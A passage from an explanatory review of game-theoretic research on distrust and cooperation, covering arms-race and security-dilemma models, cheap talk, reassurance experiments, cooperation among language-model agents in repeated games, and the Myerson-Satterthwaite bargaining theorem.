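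B may not always refuse after seeing a hostile-looking move. Suppose B initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that A is a committed refuser, and expects a normal A to cooperate. If *e* is 0.1, a hostile-looking move raises B's suspicion to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or 53 per cent, which is above B's threshold of 1/3, so B refuses. If *e* is 0.25, the same move raises B's suspicion to only 31 per cent, and B cooperates. More frequent misperceptions can therefore make B more likely to cooperate after a hostile-looking move. Acemoglu and Wolitzky credit Fearon with observing that B may refuse most often when signals are moderately reliable.

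But a forgiving B can tempt A to refuse. Suppose *e* is 0.1 and B initially puts the chance that A is a committed refuser at 4 per cent. A hostile-looking move raises that to only 29 per cent, so B forgives it. Suppose also that A puts the chance that B is a committed refuser at 40 per cent, and knows that a normal B will cooperate whatever it sees. A then expects a payoff of 0.3 from refusing and 0.2 from cooperating, so it refuses. If B always matched the move it saw, A would cooperate, because 40 per cent is below the threshold of 4/9. In the only equilibrium in such a case, both players randomise, and B forgives a hostile-looking move some of the time. This analysis covers a single encounter. In repeated dealings, the players have chances to reassure each other but also more moves to misread.

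### How slight doubt can unravel cooperation

Baliga and Sjöström (2004) showed in *Arms Races and Negotiations* that even a 1 per cent chance of meeting a committed refuser can make refusal the only equilibrium, if players also differ in how much distrust they can tolerate. By the calculations above, so small a chance should rarely matter. They formalised an idea of the economist Thomas Schelling, who imagined an armed householder meeting an armed burglar at night. Neither wants to shoot, but either might because he thinks the other is about to, or that the other expects him to.

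In the model, two countries decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. A country that stays unarmed while the other builds loses *d*. Building costs *c*, and each country knows only its own cost. It also brings a small advantage *v* if the other country doesn't build. A country whose cost is below *v* builds whatever it expects the other to do. Every other country is in an assurance game, and should stay unarmed if the chance that the other will build is at most (*c* − *v*)/(*d* − *v*). This threshold depends on the country's own cost, and is close to zero if that cost is barely above *v*.

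If *d* = 10, *v* = 0.08 and costs are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 8, only 1 per cent of countries have costs below 0.08 and are certain to build. Some others cannot tolerate even a 1 per cent risk that the other country builds, so they build too, bringing the total to 2.2 per cent. Countries that cannot tolerate a 2.2 per cent risk then build, and the total rises to 3.8 per cent, then 5.7. After thirteen rounds it passes 80 per cent, which is more than even the most tolerant country can accept, and in the next round everyone builds. An arms race is the only equilibrium, although in 98 per cent of pairings both countries would rather that neither built.

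This happens for every *v*, however small, only if the share of countries with costs of *c* or less is at least *c*/*d* at every level of *c*. Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition. It fails if countries with low costs are rare. For example, if only 5 per cent of countries have costs below 4, and those costs are spread evenly over that range, the process stops with about one country in a thousand building, and peace is an equilibrium again.

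So slight doubt about whether the other country is a committed builder causes the arms race only if each country is also very unsure how much the other minds building. If both knew that their costs were close to 4, a 1 per cent risk would not worry either of them.

The process also requires each country to be uncertain about the other's cost. If both know that B's cost is 4, A knows that B will not build because of a 1 per cent risk. A then has no reason to build unless its own cost is below *v*, and the process stops at the first step. In the earlier case, one side's distrust was enough to stop both from cooperating because A's suspicion was already above its threshold. When every suspicion is small, it can do harm only if each player's suspicion increases the other's.

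The rounds in the example are steps of reasoning, and the result holds only if players follow them to the end and expect each other to do the same. A country that expected the other to stop after three steps would put the chance that the other builds at just under 6 per cent, a risk more than nine in ten countries could tolerate. The result proves that fully rational players can lose a cooperative gain because of a tiny doubt, but it offers little evidence about how often real players do.

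### When cheap talk repairs it

Suppose the two countries can exchange messages before they decide. Economists call this cheap talk if the messages aren't binding and don't directly affect payoffs. It's hard to see how such messages could help. Each country wants the other to stay unarmed, whatever it plans to do itself, so a country that plans to arm has as much reason to promise peace as one that doesn't.

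Baliga and Sjöström prove that the obvious arrangement fails. If countries with low costs announced themselves as hawks and the rest as doves, an arms race would still be certain. They found an equilibrium that works by having the countries in between call themselves hawks. Solving their equations for the example above gives these groups:

| Group | Cost of building | Share | Message | Decision |
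|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Below 1.12 | 14% | Dove | Builds |
| Fairly tough | 1.12 to 1.58 | 6% | Hawk | Stays unarmed only if the other says "hawk" |
| Normal | Above 1.58 | 80% | Dove | Stays unarmed only if the other says "dove" |

Each group does best by sending its own message. Very tough countries want the other side unarmed, and they are most likely to get this by saying "dove", since most countries that say it are normal. Normal countries also say "dove", because building is expensive for them and they would rather run a small risk of betrayal than start an arms race. A fairly tough country mainly wants to match what the other does. It says "hawk" because it then knows exactly what to expect, since two hawks both stay unarmed and a hawk and a dove both build.

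The messages stop the unravelling because they separate the fairly tough countries from those that say "dove". Normal countries can tolerate the remaining risk that a country saying "dove" is lying, and fear no longer spreads to them through the fairly tough countries.

When the two countries in the example can talk, both stay unarmed in 65 per cent of pairings, compared with none when they can't. In another 22 per cent, a very tough country arms against a normal one that believed it, and the remaining 13 per cent end in an arms race. If only one country in ten thousand were certain to build, both would stay unarmed about 95 per cent of the time. The figure approaches 100 per cent as such countries become rarer still.

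Some betrayal is unavoidable, because a country committed to building weapons will never reveal this if doing so would make the other side arm. Baliga and Sjöström give Hitler as an example of an insincere dove. In 1935 he signed a naval agreement with Britain that he didn't intend to respect, and the British thought trusting him was worth the risk. The peaceful result isn't guaranteed either, since there is always another equilibrium in which both countries ignore what they hear. Talk also doesn't help if each side is known to prefer building weapons no matter what the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

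### Doubt about a shared situation

Acharya and Ramsay (2013) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about talk in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*. In their model, the players are unsure about a fact that affects them both, such as the balance between attack and defence. Two countries face a prisoner's dilemma if military technology favours attack and an assurance game if it favours defence. Each country has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the balance.

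The two farms could be in the same position. Suppose both would keep their bargain if water were plentiful but cheat if it were scarce. Each farm measures the water table with a private gauge that may be slightly off. Two high readings would make both farms certain that water was plentiful, so one might expect them to keep the bargain.

Acharya and Ramsay prove that the farms may still refuse to cooperate, however accurate their gauges are. Suppose there were a lowest reading at which either farm would cooperate. A farm with that reading would think the other's reading equally likely to be higher or lower, and the other farm would refuse if its reading were lower. The first farm would therefore face at least a 50 per cent chance of refusal. With *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 1 it can tolerate only 33 per cent, so it would refuse too. This contradicts the supposition, so neither farm cooperates at any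 reading.

The weak point is what each farm knows about the other's knowledge. Suppose A's gauge is exact, B's is off by at most one centimetre, and water is scarce at zero or below. With a reading just above 1, a farm is certain that water is plentiful. It needs a reading above 2 to be certain that the other is certain, and above 3 to be certain that the other is certain that it is certain. Each further step requires a higher reading, so no reading is high enough for all of them. Acharya and Ramsay treat this endless chain as a metaphor for leaders' deep fears about how others see them, not as a literal account of how leaders reason.

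Risk dominance decides the outcome here. If *l* were 0.25, a farm could tolerate a 67 per cent chance of refusal, and the argument would fail. The threshold is 50 per cent because the errors are symmetric, and Acharya and Ramsay show that other error patterns can change it.

They then let the players talk. In the version with the gauges, if only one side can speak and has a limited list of messages, neither side ever cooperates. If both sides can speak but each has only two messages, they prove that cooperation again fails when the players' thresholds are below 1/8, but this proof doesn't apply to the main example. They acknowledge that they have no general result and that some richer exchange of messages might work.

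Baliga and Sjöström's remedy depends on countries with different costs wanting different things from the conversation. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, a player's payoffs don't depend on its reading. Whether a farm means to cheat or to keep the bargain, it wants the other farm to cooperate, so it sends whichever message is most encouraging.

This holds only if *g* is above zero. If *g* is negative, a player who intends to refuse would rather the other refused too, so it has no reason to falsely promise to cooperate. Two offices choosing software might be in this position, since one that keeps the old program is better off if the other does too. Acharya and Ramsay give an example with *g* = −0.25 and *l* = 2 in which messages from one side make cooperation possible. They think such payoffs are implausible for countries deciding whether to attack.

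The farms could solve this problem with a single gauge that both can see. If both know the level, and both know that they know it, the chain of doubts never starts. They would then be playing an ordinary assurance game, in which mutual cooperation is again an equilibrium, though not the only one.

### Beliefs about altruism, and confidence in them

So far, some players have been normal and others hostile by assumption. In *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, a draft dated September 2026, Hashidate derives a similar distinction from altruism. Two players play a prisoner's dilemma for money, and each counts a fraction of the other's earnings as its own gain.

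In one example, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both refuse. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets −2 and the other gets 2. A player who adds half of the other's earnings to its own values mutual cooperation at 1.5, mutual refusal at 0, exploiting a cooperator at 1 and being exploited at −1. This is an assurance game, and the player should cooperate if the chance that the other refuses is at most 1/3. More generally, a player who expects cooperation will cooperate if it counts at least a third of the other's earnings, while one who expects a refusal will cooperate only if it counts them in full. If every player counts more than a third but less than all of the other's earnings, mutual cooperation and mutual refusal are both equilibria.

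Hashidate's example shows that two equally generous populations can behave in opposite ways because their members have different expectations. Hashidate attributes the two equilibria to altruism being private, but every player in the example has assurance-game preferences, so the same two equilibria would exist if everyone's altruism were public.

The draft's most distinctive claim is that cooperation also requires confidence in one's beliefs. Hashidate assumes that the less confident players are in their estimate of others' altruism, the more pessimistic the estimate they act on. In the numerical example, a fully confident player puts the chance that its partner is altruistic enough at 64 per cent. As confidence falls, this drops to 57, 36 and then about 1 per cent. Hashidate takes cooperation to fail below 50 per cent, which happens when the confidence parameter, on a scale from zero to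 infinity, is below about 10.28.

The argument has a serious gap, because pessimism should make the players in this example more cooperative. The payoffs are 5 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual refusal, 10 for an exploiter and 0 for the victim. Cooperating with a refuser lowers a player's own payoff by only 1 and raises the other's by 9, so even a mildly altruistic player is willing to do it. By Hashidate's own formula, players with these payoffs need less altruism to cooperate when they expect a refusal. The result about confidence avoids this problem only by ignoring how the partner responds to its own expectations, which Hashidate acknowledges is an approximation. The result also requires the original estimate to favour cooperation already.

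The claim is more plausible for assurance games, where pessimism does discourage cooperation, but the draft doesn't prove it for them. Suppose a player's best estimate of *m* is 0.25, but it thinks the true figure could be as high as 0.4. If it prepares for the worst, it refuses to cooperate, because 0.4 is above the threshold of 1/3. An expected-utility maximiser would use the average of the possible values, so it would cooperate however unsure it was, as long as that average stayed at 0.25.

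## How distrust persists or is overcome in repeated dealings

Mistaken distrust often persists even between parties that meet many times and can learn from experience, because a party that always refuses to cooperate sees little evidence of how the other would respond to cooperation. If A refuses, a hostile B refuses too, and so does a normal B that answers in kind. B's refusal is equally likely whether or not B is hostile, so A's suspicion doesn't change, however often they meet.

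In the previous section's example, where A moves first and B misreads one cooperative move in ten, A should cooperate only if its suspicion of B is at most 4/9, or about 44 per cent. If A's suspicion starts at 50 per cent, A refuses to cooperate, learns nothing about B, and so refuses again the next time. Economists call this a learning trap, in which someone who stops trying an option also stops learning about it.

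If A were patient, it could escape this distrust by cooperating once to test B. Cooperating once gives A an average payoff of −0.1, but there is a 45 per cent chance that B will cooperate in reply. That would prove that B is normal and make each later encounter worth 0.8 to A, so even one further encounter is enough to justify the trial. Acemoglu and Wolitzky exclude such trials by assuming that players care only about the current encounter. This assumption probably makes their model too pessimistic about far-sighted parties, though it may suit a minister who will leave office before the benefits arrive.

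In the repeated model, the players take turns moving first, their types never change, and each learns about the other only from the other's opening moves. Suppose that two normal players each begin with a suspicion of 20 per cent, and the payoffs and misperception rate are as before. A cooperates in the first encounter, but B misreads the move as hostile. What happens next depends on whether A knows about the mistake.

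### Misperceptions known to both sides

B's suspicion rises from 20 to 71 per cent, so B refuses when its turn comes to open. If A knows what B saw, A's suspicion stays at 20 per cent, because even a normal B would have refused, and A cooperates again on its next turn. B sees this move correctly nine times in ten. Only a normal player's move can look cooperative, so seeing one proves to B that A is normal, and B starts to cooperate as well. If the second attempt fails, A makes a third. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two normal players reach lasting peace with probability 1.

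Two farms that share a water meter can both see the same reading. If the meter jams and wrongly shows that farm A has taken farm B's share, A knows why B has turned hostile and how to put things right.

### Misperceptions known to one side

Now suppose that A can't tell what B saw. When B refuses, A has three explanations: B is bad, B misread A's opening move, or A has just misread B's. The chance of at least one misreading in two moves is 19 per cent, so A's suspicion becomes

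0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.19) = 57 per cent

This is above 4/9, so A refuses on its next turn. B expected a refusal whether A was normal or bad, so B learns nothing from it. Neither player ever cooperates again, although both are normal and have reasoned correctly from what they saw.

The first encounter decides the outcome in this example. If B sees A's opening move correctly, it knows from then on that A is normal and can keep cooperating until A notices. One pair of normal players in ten therefore falls into the trap. If initial suspicion were 10 per cent instead of 20, A's suspicion would rise only to 37 per cent and A would try again. But if players also misread only one move in a hundred, A's suspicion would rise to 85 per cent, because a refusal is stronger evidence of hostility when mistakes are rare.

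Acemoglu and Wolitzky think that most real misperceptions are of this private kind. They give the example of Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, which most Americans saw as consistent with the status quo and China saw as a significant escalation. They also quote the historian Richard English on Northern Ireland: "Everyone claims to be reacting appropriately to someone else's violence." Their statistical evidence is less direct. Croatian villages that could receive Serbian radio, which carried nationalist programmes made for Serbian listeners, voted more for extreme Croatian nationalist parties. This is evidence that one side's domestic messages can raise hostility on the other, but not of a spiral, which would require the Serbs to react in turn.

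### Short memories and recurring conflict

In the third version, misperceptions are again private, but each player remembers only the other's most recent opening move. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest thinking of each side as a series of generations. The young know whether the two groups are fighting and how long ago the groups first met, but not how the fighting began.

Forgetting makes a current conflict less informative about the other side, because one misreading can start a long conflict and the chances for a misreading accumulate over time. In the example, a player who sees a refusal in the first encounter has a suspicion of 71 per cent. The figure falls to 57, 48 and 42 per cent in the second, third and fourth encounters. The last of these is below 4/9, so whoever opens the fifth encounter cooperates regardless of what it has just seen. Peace then lasts until the next misreading, with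 further fresh starts in the ninth encounter, the thirteenth and so on. If players do not know the date, the cycles still occur, but at irregular intervals.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky use Colombia as their historical example. Liberals and Conservatives there fought repeatedly from 1851 to 1902, coexisted mostly peacefully for four decades, began a long civil war in 1948, and agreed to share power in 1957. Hard-line leaders made that agreement, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky take as a sign that trust had changed while preferences had not, although exhaustion would also explain it.

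The cycles bear on an older dispute about how much conflict is tragic, meaning that both sides would have preferred peace. Andrew Kydd concluded from a model of a single encounter that such cases are "likely to be a small proportion of observed conflicts", especially as information improves. We can check this with the example above. Suppose that one player in five really is bad, so that 36 per cent of pairs contain at least one bad player and never have peace. The table counts every encounter without mutual cooperation as conflict, and shows the long-run share of conflict that occurs between two normal players.

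| Chance of misreading a cooperative move | Encounters between fresh starts (short memory) | Time two normal players spend in conflict (short memory) | Tragic share of all conflict, short memory | Tragic share of all conflict, full memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 23% | 29% | 15% |
| 1% | 30 | 14% | 20% | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 289 | 13% | 19% | 0.2% |

With full memory, Kydd's claim holds up well. Tragic conflict becomes rare as misreadings become rare, even though traps are permanent. With short memories, tragic conflict levels off at about a fifth of all conflict, because rarer misreadings start fewer conflicts but make each one last longer. Some people would still call a fifth small, but such conflict does not disappear with better information, which clearly contradicts that part of Kydd's claim.

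A mediator who only helps the parties see each other's actions more clearly may therefore achieve little. If the initial suspicion were 5 per cent instead of 20, two normal players with short memories would spend less than 3 per cent of their time in conflict once misreadings were very rare. Acemoglu and Wolitzky favour reducing suspicion and misperception together, or letting each side find out what the other has misread. They also think a leader can break a cycle of conflict with an act that is hard to misread, such as Nelson Mandela wearing the jersey of South Africa's rugby team, long a symbol of apartheid, at the 1995 World Cup.

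### Kydd's reassurance game

So far, untrustworthy players have always refused to cooperate, so any cooperation proved good faith. But a cleverer opponent might cooperate over something small in order to cheat over something large. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), Kydd argues that trustworthy players can still prove themselves if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

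*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) later tested a two-round version of the game, in which the players choose at the same time in each round. In the second round, a trustworthy player gets 2 from mutual cooperation, 1 from exploiting a cooperator, 0 from mutual refusal and −1 from being exploited. An untrustworthy player's payoffs are the same except that it gets 2 from exploiting a cooperator and 1 from mutual cooperation. The first round has the same payoffs multiplied by the stakes, *z*. If the second round were the only one, a trustworthy player would cooperate only if it was at least 50 per cent sure that the other player would cooperate.

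Suppose each player thinks there is only a one-third chance that the other is trustworthy. Suppose also that in the first round, trustworthy players cooperate and untrustworthy players refuse, and that in the second, trustworthy players cooperate only with someone who cooperated in the first. The table shows a player's expected payoff over both rounds for each first move.

| First-round stakes (*z*) | Trustworthy, cooperates first | Trustworthy, refuses first | Untrustworthy, cooperates first | Untrustworthy, refuses first |
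|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1.33 | −0.67 | 2.67 |

At stakes of 0.4, an untrustworthy player gains by pretending to be trustworthy, so cooperation is only weak evidence of trustworthiness. At stakes of 4, even a trustworthy player is afraid to cooperate. At stakes of 1, each player does best by revealing whether it is trustworthy, and two trustworthy players can then cooperate safely in the second round.

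A trustworthy player accepts the risk of being exploited because the first round lets it learn whether the other player is trustworthy. At this level of trust, its possible gains and losses in that round cancel out, leaving a one-third chance of finding a partner and earning 2 in the second round. An untrustworthy player who cooperates runs the same risk and also gives up the chance to exploit a cooperator immediately. Cooperation is therefore always less attractive to an untrustworthy player than to a trustworthy one, and some level of stakes deters only the untrustworthy.

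If *q* is the probability that the other player is trustworthy, and *q* is below 1/2, the types separate when

2*q* ≤ *z* ≤ 2*q* / (1 − 2*q*)

For *q* = 1/3, *z* must lie between 0.67 and 2. A suitable range exists for every *q* above zero, which is why Kydd wrote that states who want only security can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". This contradicts the offensive realists, international relations theorists who hold that states can never be confident of each other's intentions and must assume the worst.

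However, the range becomes very narrow when trust is low. At *q* = 0.1 it runs from 0.20 to 0.25, and at *q* = 0.01 from 0.0200 to 0.0204. A first deal with stakes of 0.22 would work if trust was 10 per cent, but at 12 per cent the stakes would be low enough for an untrustworthy party to fake cooperation. Very suspicious parties would therefore need to know each other's suspicions more precisely than they are likely to. Mutual refusal in both rounds is also an equilibrium at any level of trust. Kydd sets it aside as unrealistic for players who trust each other enough to cooperate, but this reasoning is less convincing when trust is low.

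### Reassurance in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested the game on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, at Purdue University. In each of 18 sessions, participants played between 24 and 43 games with randomly chosen partners. The computer made each player trustworthy with a probability of 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3, which both players knew. It also set the first-round stakes at one of six levels from 0.2 to 2. In the second round, a trustworthy player earned $1 from mutual cooperation, $0.67 from exploiting, $0.33 from mutual refusal and nothing if exploited. Between the rounds, players saw each other's first move, guessed the other's type for a $0.50 prize, and said how confident they were.

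Cooperation was a more reliable sign of trustworthiness when the stakes were higher. Fewer than 60 per cent of cooperative signals came from trustworthy players at the lowest stakes, compared with nearly 85 per cent at the highest. Players also trusted a cooperative partner more when the stakes had been higher. Two trustworthy players were most likely to cooperate in the second round after a first round with intermediate stakes.

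Pairs of trustworthy players cooperated in the second round much less often than Kydd's theory predicts. According to the theory, they should always have done so in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. With all levels of trust pooled, their cooperation rate peaked at just over 40 per cent, at stakes of 0.6. Even when two players in three were trustworthy, the rate peaked at 54 per cent. When only one in three was trustworthy, these pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at intermediate stakes.

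Part of the shortfall came from players who refused to cooperate when cooperating had the higher expected payoff. In conditions where trustworthy players should have cooperated in the first round, given how others actually behaved, they refused 43.4 per cent of the time. With high trust and stakes of 0.6, refusing earned an average of $0.65 and cooperating $0.91. Risk aversion may explain some of this, but it would have to be extreme with sums this small. Yoder and Haynes point to beliefs instead. After seeing a partner cooperate, players who had refused raised their trust less than players who had cooperated. The refusers also guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the cooperators.

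A learning trap can't explain this difference, because both players saw each other's first move whatever they chose. The refusers had the evidence but inferred less from it. Play also changed little over a session, so practice didn't solve the problem. Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that government officials may reason better than students playing for small sums. The results are stronger evidence about which stakes work best than about how often real reassurance fails.

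*Mutual uncertainty and credible reassurance* (2020), another experiment by the same researchers, studied issues on which neither side knows what the other would count as cooperative. It's hard to fake a concession without knowing what the other side wants, and senders did tend to reveal their true preferences. Receivers judged those preferences more accurately as a result, but were no more confident in their judgements. A party that correctly judges the other to be friendly may therefore still be too unsure to act on it.

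### Signals that only the trusting believe

The reassurance game assumes that everyone reads a costly signal the same way. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, doubted this and ran two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The people most likely to revise their beliefs were those who needed reassurance least, so costly signals drove opinions further apart.

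Different starting levels of trust don't easily explain this pattern on their own. Suppose one person is 20 per cent sure that a foreign government is trustworthy and another is 60 per cent sure. If both think a trustworthy government is three times as likely as an untrustworthy one to make a certain concession, seeing it raises their estimates to 43 and 82 per cent, an increase of about 22 points each. But if the more suspicious person thinks an untrustworthy government would be just as likely to make the concession, as a trick, that person's estimate stays at 20 per cent. Kertzer and colleagues attribute the pattern to motivated scepticism, the tendency to dismiss information that conflicts with one's general outlook. In either case, a government making a concession needs to know how much the recipient will think it is giving up.

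People may also give hostile acts more weight than friendly ones. In *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of the US public, respondents saw mobilising a small part of an army as convincing evidence of hostility, but did not see even a large withdrawal as conciliatory. This is nearly the reverse of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, in which one cooperative act proves good faith and a hostile-looking one may be a mistake. If real observers resemble these respondents, conflicts will last longer than the model implies, even where both sides know what was misread.

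### Language models with long memories

Language-model agents can keep an exact transcript of everything their partners have done. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether having this record helps them cooperate. They had copies of the same model play each other in four games: the prisoner's dilemma; a public goods game, in which players pay into a common fund; a trust game, in which one player risks resources that the other may keep; and the traveller's dilemma, in which two players name claims and the lower claimant gains at the other's expense. They used seven open models, ran games of up to 500 rounds, and let the agents see the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. In the prompt, they told the agents to aim for long-term reward and said that another round was very likely.

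Most agents cooperated little with no history. A short history usually increased cooperation, but a longer one reduced it in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game.

| Model and game | Cooperation with 2 rounds visible | Cooperation with 80 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 75.4% | 4.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 51.2% | 9.5% |
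| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveller's dilemma | 88.9% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 99.8% | 100% |

To test whether the agents were merely struggling with long prompts, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds visible in the trust game but replaced all but the latest two with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models, so the content of the history mattered more than its length. When they paired agents that saw 2 rounds with agents that saw 80, the agents with longer histories cooperated less, by 28 percentage points in one model's trust game.

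These results agree with Acemoglu and Wolitzky's that forgetting can help parties recover from an old quarrel, but they fit poorly in other ways. The agents saw each other's moves, so they had nothing to misread, and in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model two normal players who know of every misreading end up at peace. The comparison is loose, because in a single round of these games refusing yields a higher payoff than cooperating. Even so, standard theory gives no reason why a longer record should hurt. An agent that sees 80 rounds can follow any strategy open to an agent that sees 2 by ignoring the other 78.

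The agents' reasoning may explain why they cooperated less with longer histories. When Liu and colleagues counted words in the agents' written reasoning, terms such as "betray" and "risk" were about as frequent with long histories as with short ones, while words such as "trust" and "sustain" became rarer, by 57 per cent in GPT-OSS-20B. Word counts are a crude measure of reasoning, but they suggest that the agents' attention to future gains fell more than their suspicion rose. Having the agents respond without written reasoning generally reduced the decline. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.3-70B with 80 rounds visible cooperated 100 per cent of the time without written reasoning and 6.9 per cent with it, though this was in the game where that model did worst.

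Liu and colleagues then trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples from the public goods game that contained reasoning about long-term benefits. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 50 to nearly 100 per cent in that game, and from 35 to 100 per cent in the trust game, on which it had not trained. They had selected the examples by style of reasoning rather than by move, but 98 per cent ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate regardless of the reasons. Games against a partner that tries to exploit it might show whether this happened, but games against copies of itself would not. None of the seven original models was among the strongest of 2026, so more capable agents may behave differently.

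### Beliefs that algorithms learn

Distrust can also result from the way an algorithm summarises its data. *Machine-Learning to Trust* (Spiegler, 2025) studies this in a purely mathematical model. Players act one after another, and each decides whether to help the next. Helping lowers a player's payoff by θ, which is between 0 and 1, and the player gains 1 if its successor, who sees what it did, helps it. Helping is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the probability that the successor helps by at least θ. With accurate beliefs, the players can sustain full cooperation if each always helps after seeing help and helps with probability 1 − θ after seeing a refusal.

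Spiegler's players instead use a forecasting method that penalises complexity. It groups situations together and predicts the average behaviour in each group, and every extra group adds a cost *c*. Suppose θ is the same for everyone, and let *p* be the long-run share of players who help. For players to be willing both to help and to refuse, helping must raise the chance of being helped by exactly θ. It then pays to forecast separately for "I helped" and "I refused" only if

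*p*(1 − *p*)θ² ≥ *c*

If everyone helps, *p* is 1 and the left side is zero. The data contain no refusals, so the method merges the two situations and predicts the same treatment after either. A player who believes this forecast has no reason to help, so full cooperation cannot be sustained. With θ = 0.5 and *c* = 0.01, players can sustain a helping rate of at most about 96 per cent.

If θ is below 0.2 and *c* is still 0.01, players can't sustain any cooperation. A small difference in treatment is enough to support low-cost cooperation, but the method ignores small differences. Trust is also harder when there are many possible costs to tell apart. Spiegler proves that players can't sustain cooperation at *m* or more cost levels if 2*cm*³ is greater than 1, so when *c* = 0.01 they can sustain it at three levels at most.

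This reverses the learning trap, in which a party that never cooperates can't learn what cooperation would bring. Here, a population that nearly always cooperates can forget what it would lose by refusing. The model describes one stylised learning method, and Spiegler did not test it on real systems. The agents in *The Memory Curse* had a different problem, since they could still see old refusals and seemed to give them too much weight.

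Kang (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proving that agents playing an indefinitely repeated game will eventually come close to an equilibrium without special training. The agents must update their beliefs about each other's strategies according to probability theory, and their choices must become nearly optimal given those beliefs. Among other conditions, they must see each other's actions accurately and must not have ruled out the others' true behaviour from the start.

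Whether agents sustain cooperation depends heavily on how far ahead they look. An agent that predicts only its partner's next move and chooses the best reply can settle into an equilibrium of the single round, which in a prisoner's dilemma means refusing to cooperate. To sustain cooperation, it has to compare whole future courses of play. Kang tested three decision methods in five repeated games, with the open model Qwen 3.5-27B playing against itself, and reports that the results matched his predictions. They also fit Liu and colleagues' finding that agents that reasoned more about the long term kept cooperating.

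But Kang's theorem rules out a failure to reach equilibrium, and permanent mutual refusal is also an equilibrium. The agents' beliefs have to become accurate only about the play that actually occurs. If two agents each expect the other to refuse whatever happens, both refuse, and every round confirms their forecasts. They would satisfy the theorem without ever learning whether the other would have reciprocated cooperation.

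## What distrustful parties reveal and search for

Parties that agree to negotiate still have to find the deal that benefits them. The two farms may fail to find theirs because each hides its priorities, fearing the other would use them to get better terms.

Suppose A tells B that A values the well at 80 and the tractor at 20, and will get only 30 if they make no deal. B reveals nothing. B now knows that A will accept anything above 30, so it offers A half the well and nothing else, and refuses to discuss other terms. A earns 40 and B earns 90, whereas an even split would have given each of them 50. A's openness raised their combined earnings from 100 to 130 but lowered A's own.

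| | B reveals | B conceals |
|---|---|---|
| A reveals | A 80, B 80 | A 40, B 90 |
| A conceals | A 90, B 40 | A 50, B 50 |

With these payoffs, disclosure is a prisoner's dilemma, so both farms conceal their priorities. If they expect to keep dealing with each other, A can start with a small disclosure, such as the week it plans to plough, and see whether B reciprocates. Kydd's players limit their risk in the same way, by cooperating over small stakes first.

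### Why some worthwhile sales fail

Better rules for negotiating might seem to solve this problem. For a simple sale, however, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no rules can solve it completely. In their model, a seller owns one object that a buyer may want. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but knows only the probabilities of the other's possible values. The theorem has these conditions:

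- The two values are independent, and each can lie anywhere within a range.
- The ranges overlap, so neither party can be sure in advance that a sale is worthwhile.
- Both parties are risk-neutral, and the value each puts on the object doesn't depend on how much money they have.
- Either party can refuse to take part if it expects to lose by doing so.
- No outsider contributes money.

Under these conditions, no procedure, including haggling and sealed bids, will lead rational parties to trade in every case where the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

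The proof can cover every procedure because of the revelation principle. If both parties privately told an umpire their values, the umpire could carry out the original procedure for them, using the strategies they would have chosen themselves. Neither party would gain by lying, because a lie would only make the umpire use a strategy that the party could have chosen but didn't. A procedure with honest reports can therefore achieve whatever the original procedure could, so Myerson and Satterthwaite only had to show that such procedures fail.

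Honest procedures fail because making honesty worthwhile costs too much. If the buyer's report affects the price he pays, he has a reason to understate his value. The umpire can prevent this by charging him the lowest value he could have reported and still got the object, which is the seller's value. For the same reason, the umpire has to pay the seller the buyer's value. If the object is worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer, the buyer pays 0.4 and the seller receives 0.6. Someone else has to contribute the missing 0.2, which is the entire gain from the sale. If both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the smallest subsidy that would work averages 1/6, the same as the average gain from trade.

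Efficient trade is possible under some conditions. Suppose the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, all equally likely. A fixed price of 2 then produces a sale exactly when one is worthwhile, and neither party has a reason to lie. A fixed price also works if the seller's highest possible value is below the buyer's lowest. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) dropped the assumption about money and found that efficient trade is possible if people value the object more when they are richer and their private information doesn't affect their preferences too strongly.

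### How many sales self-interest prevents

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyses a simple procedure that shows how large the loss can be. The buyer and seller submit sealed offers at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, the object sells at the average of the two. Otherwise there is no sale.

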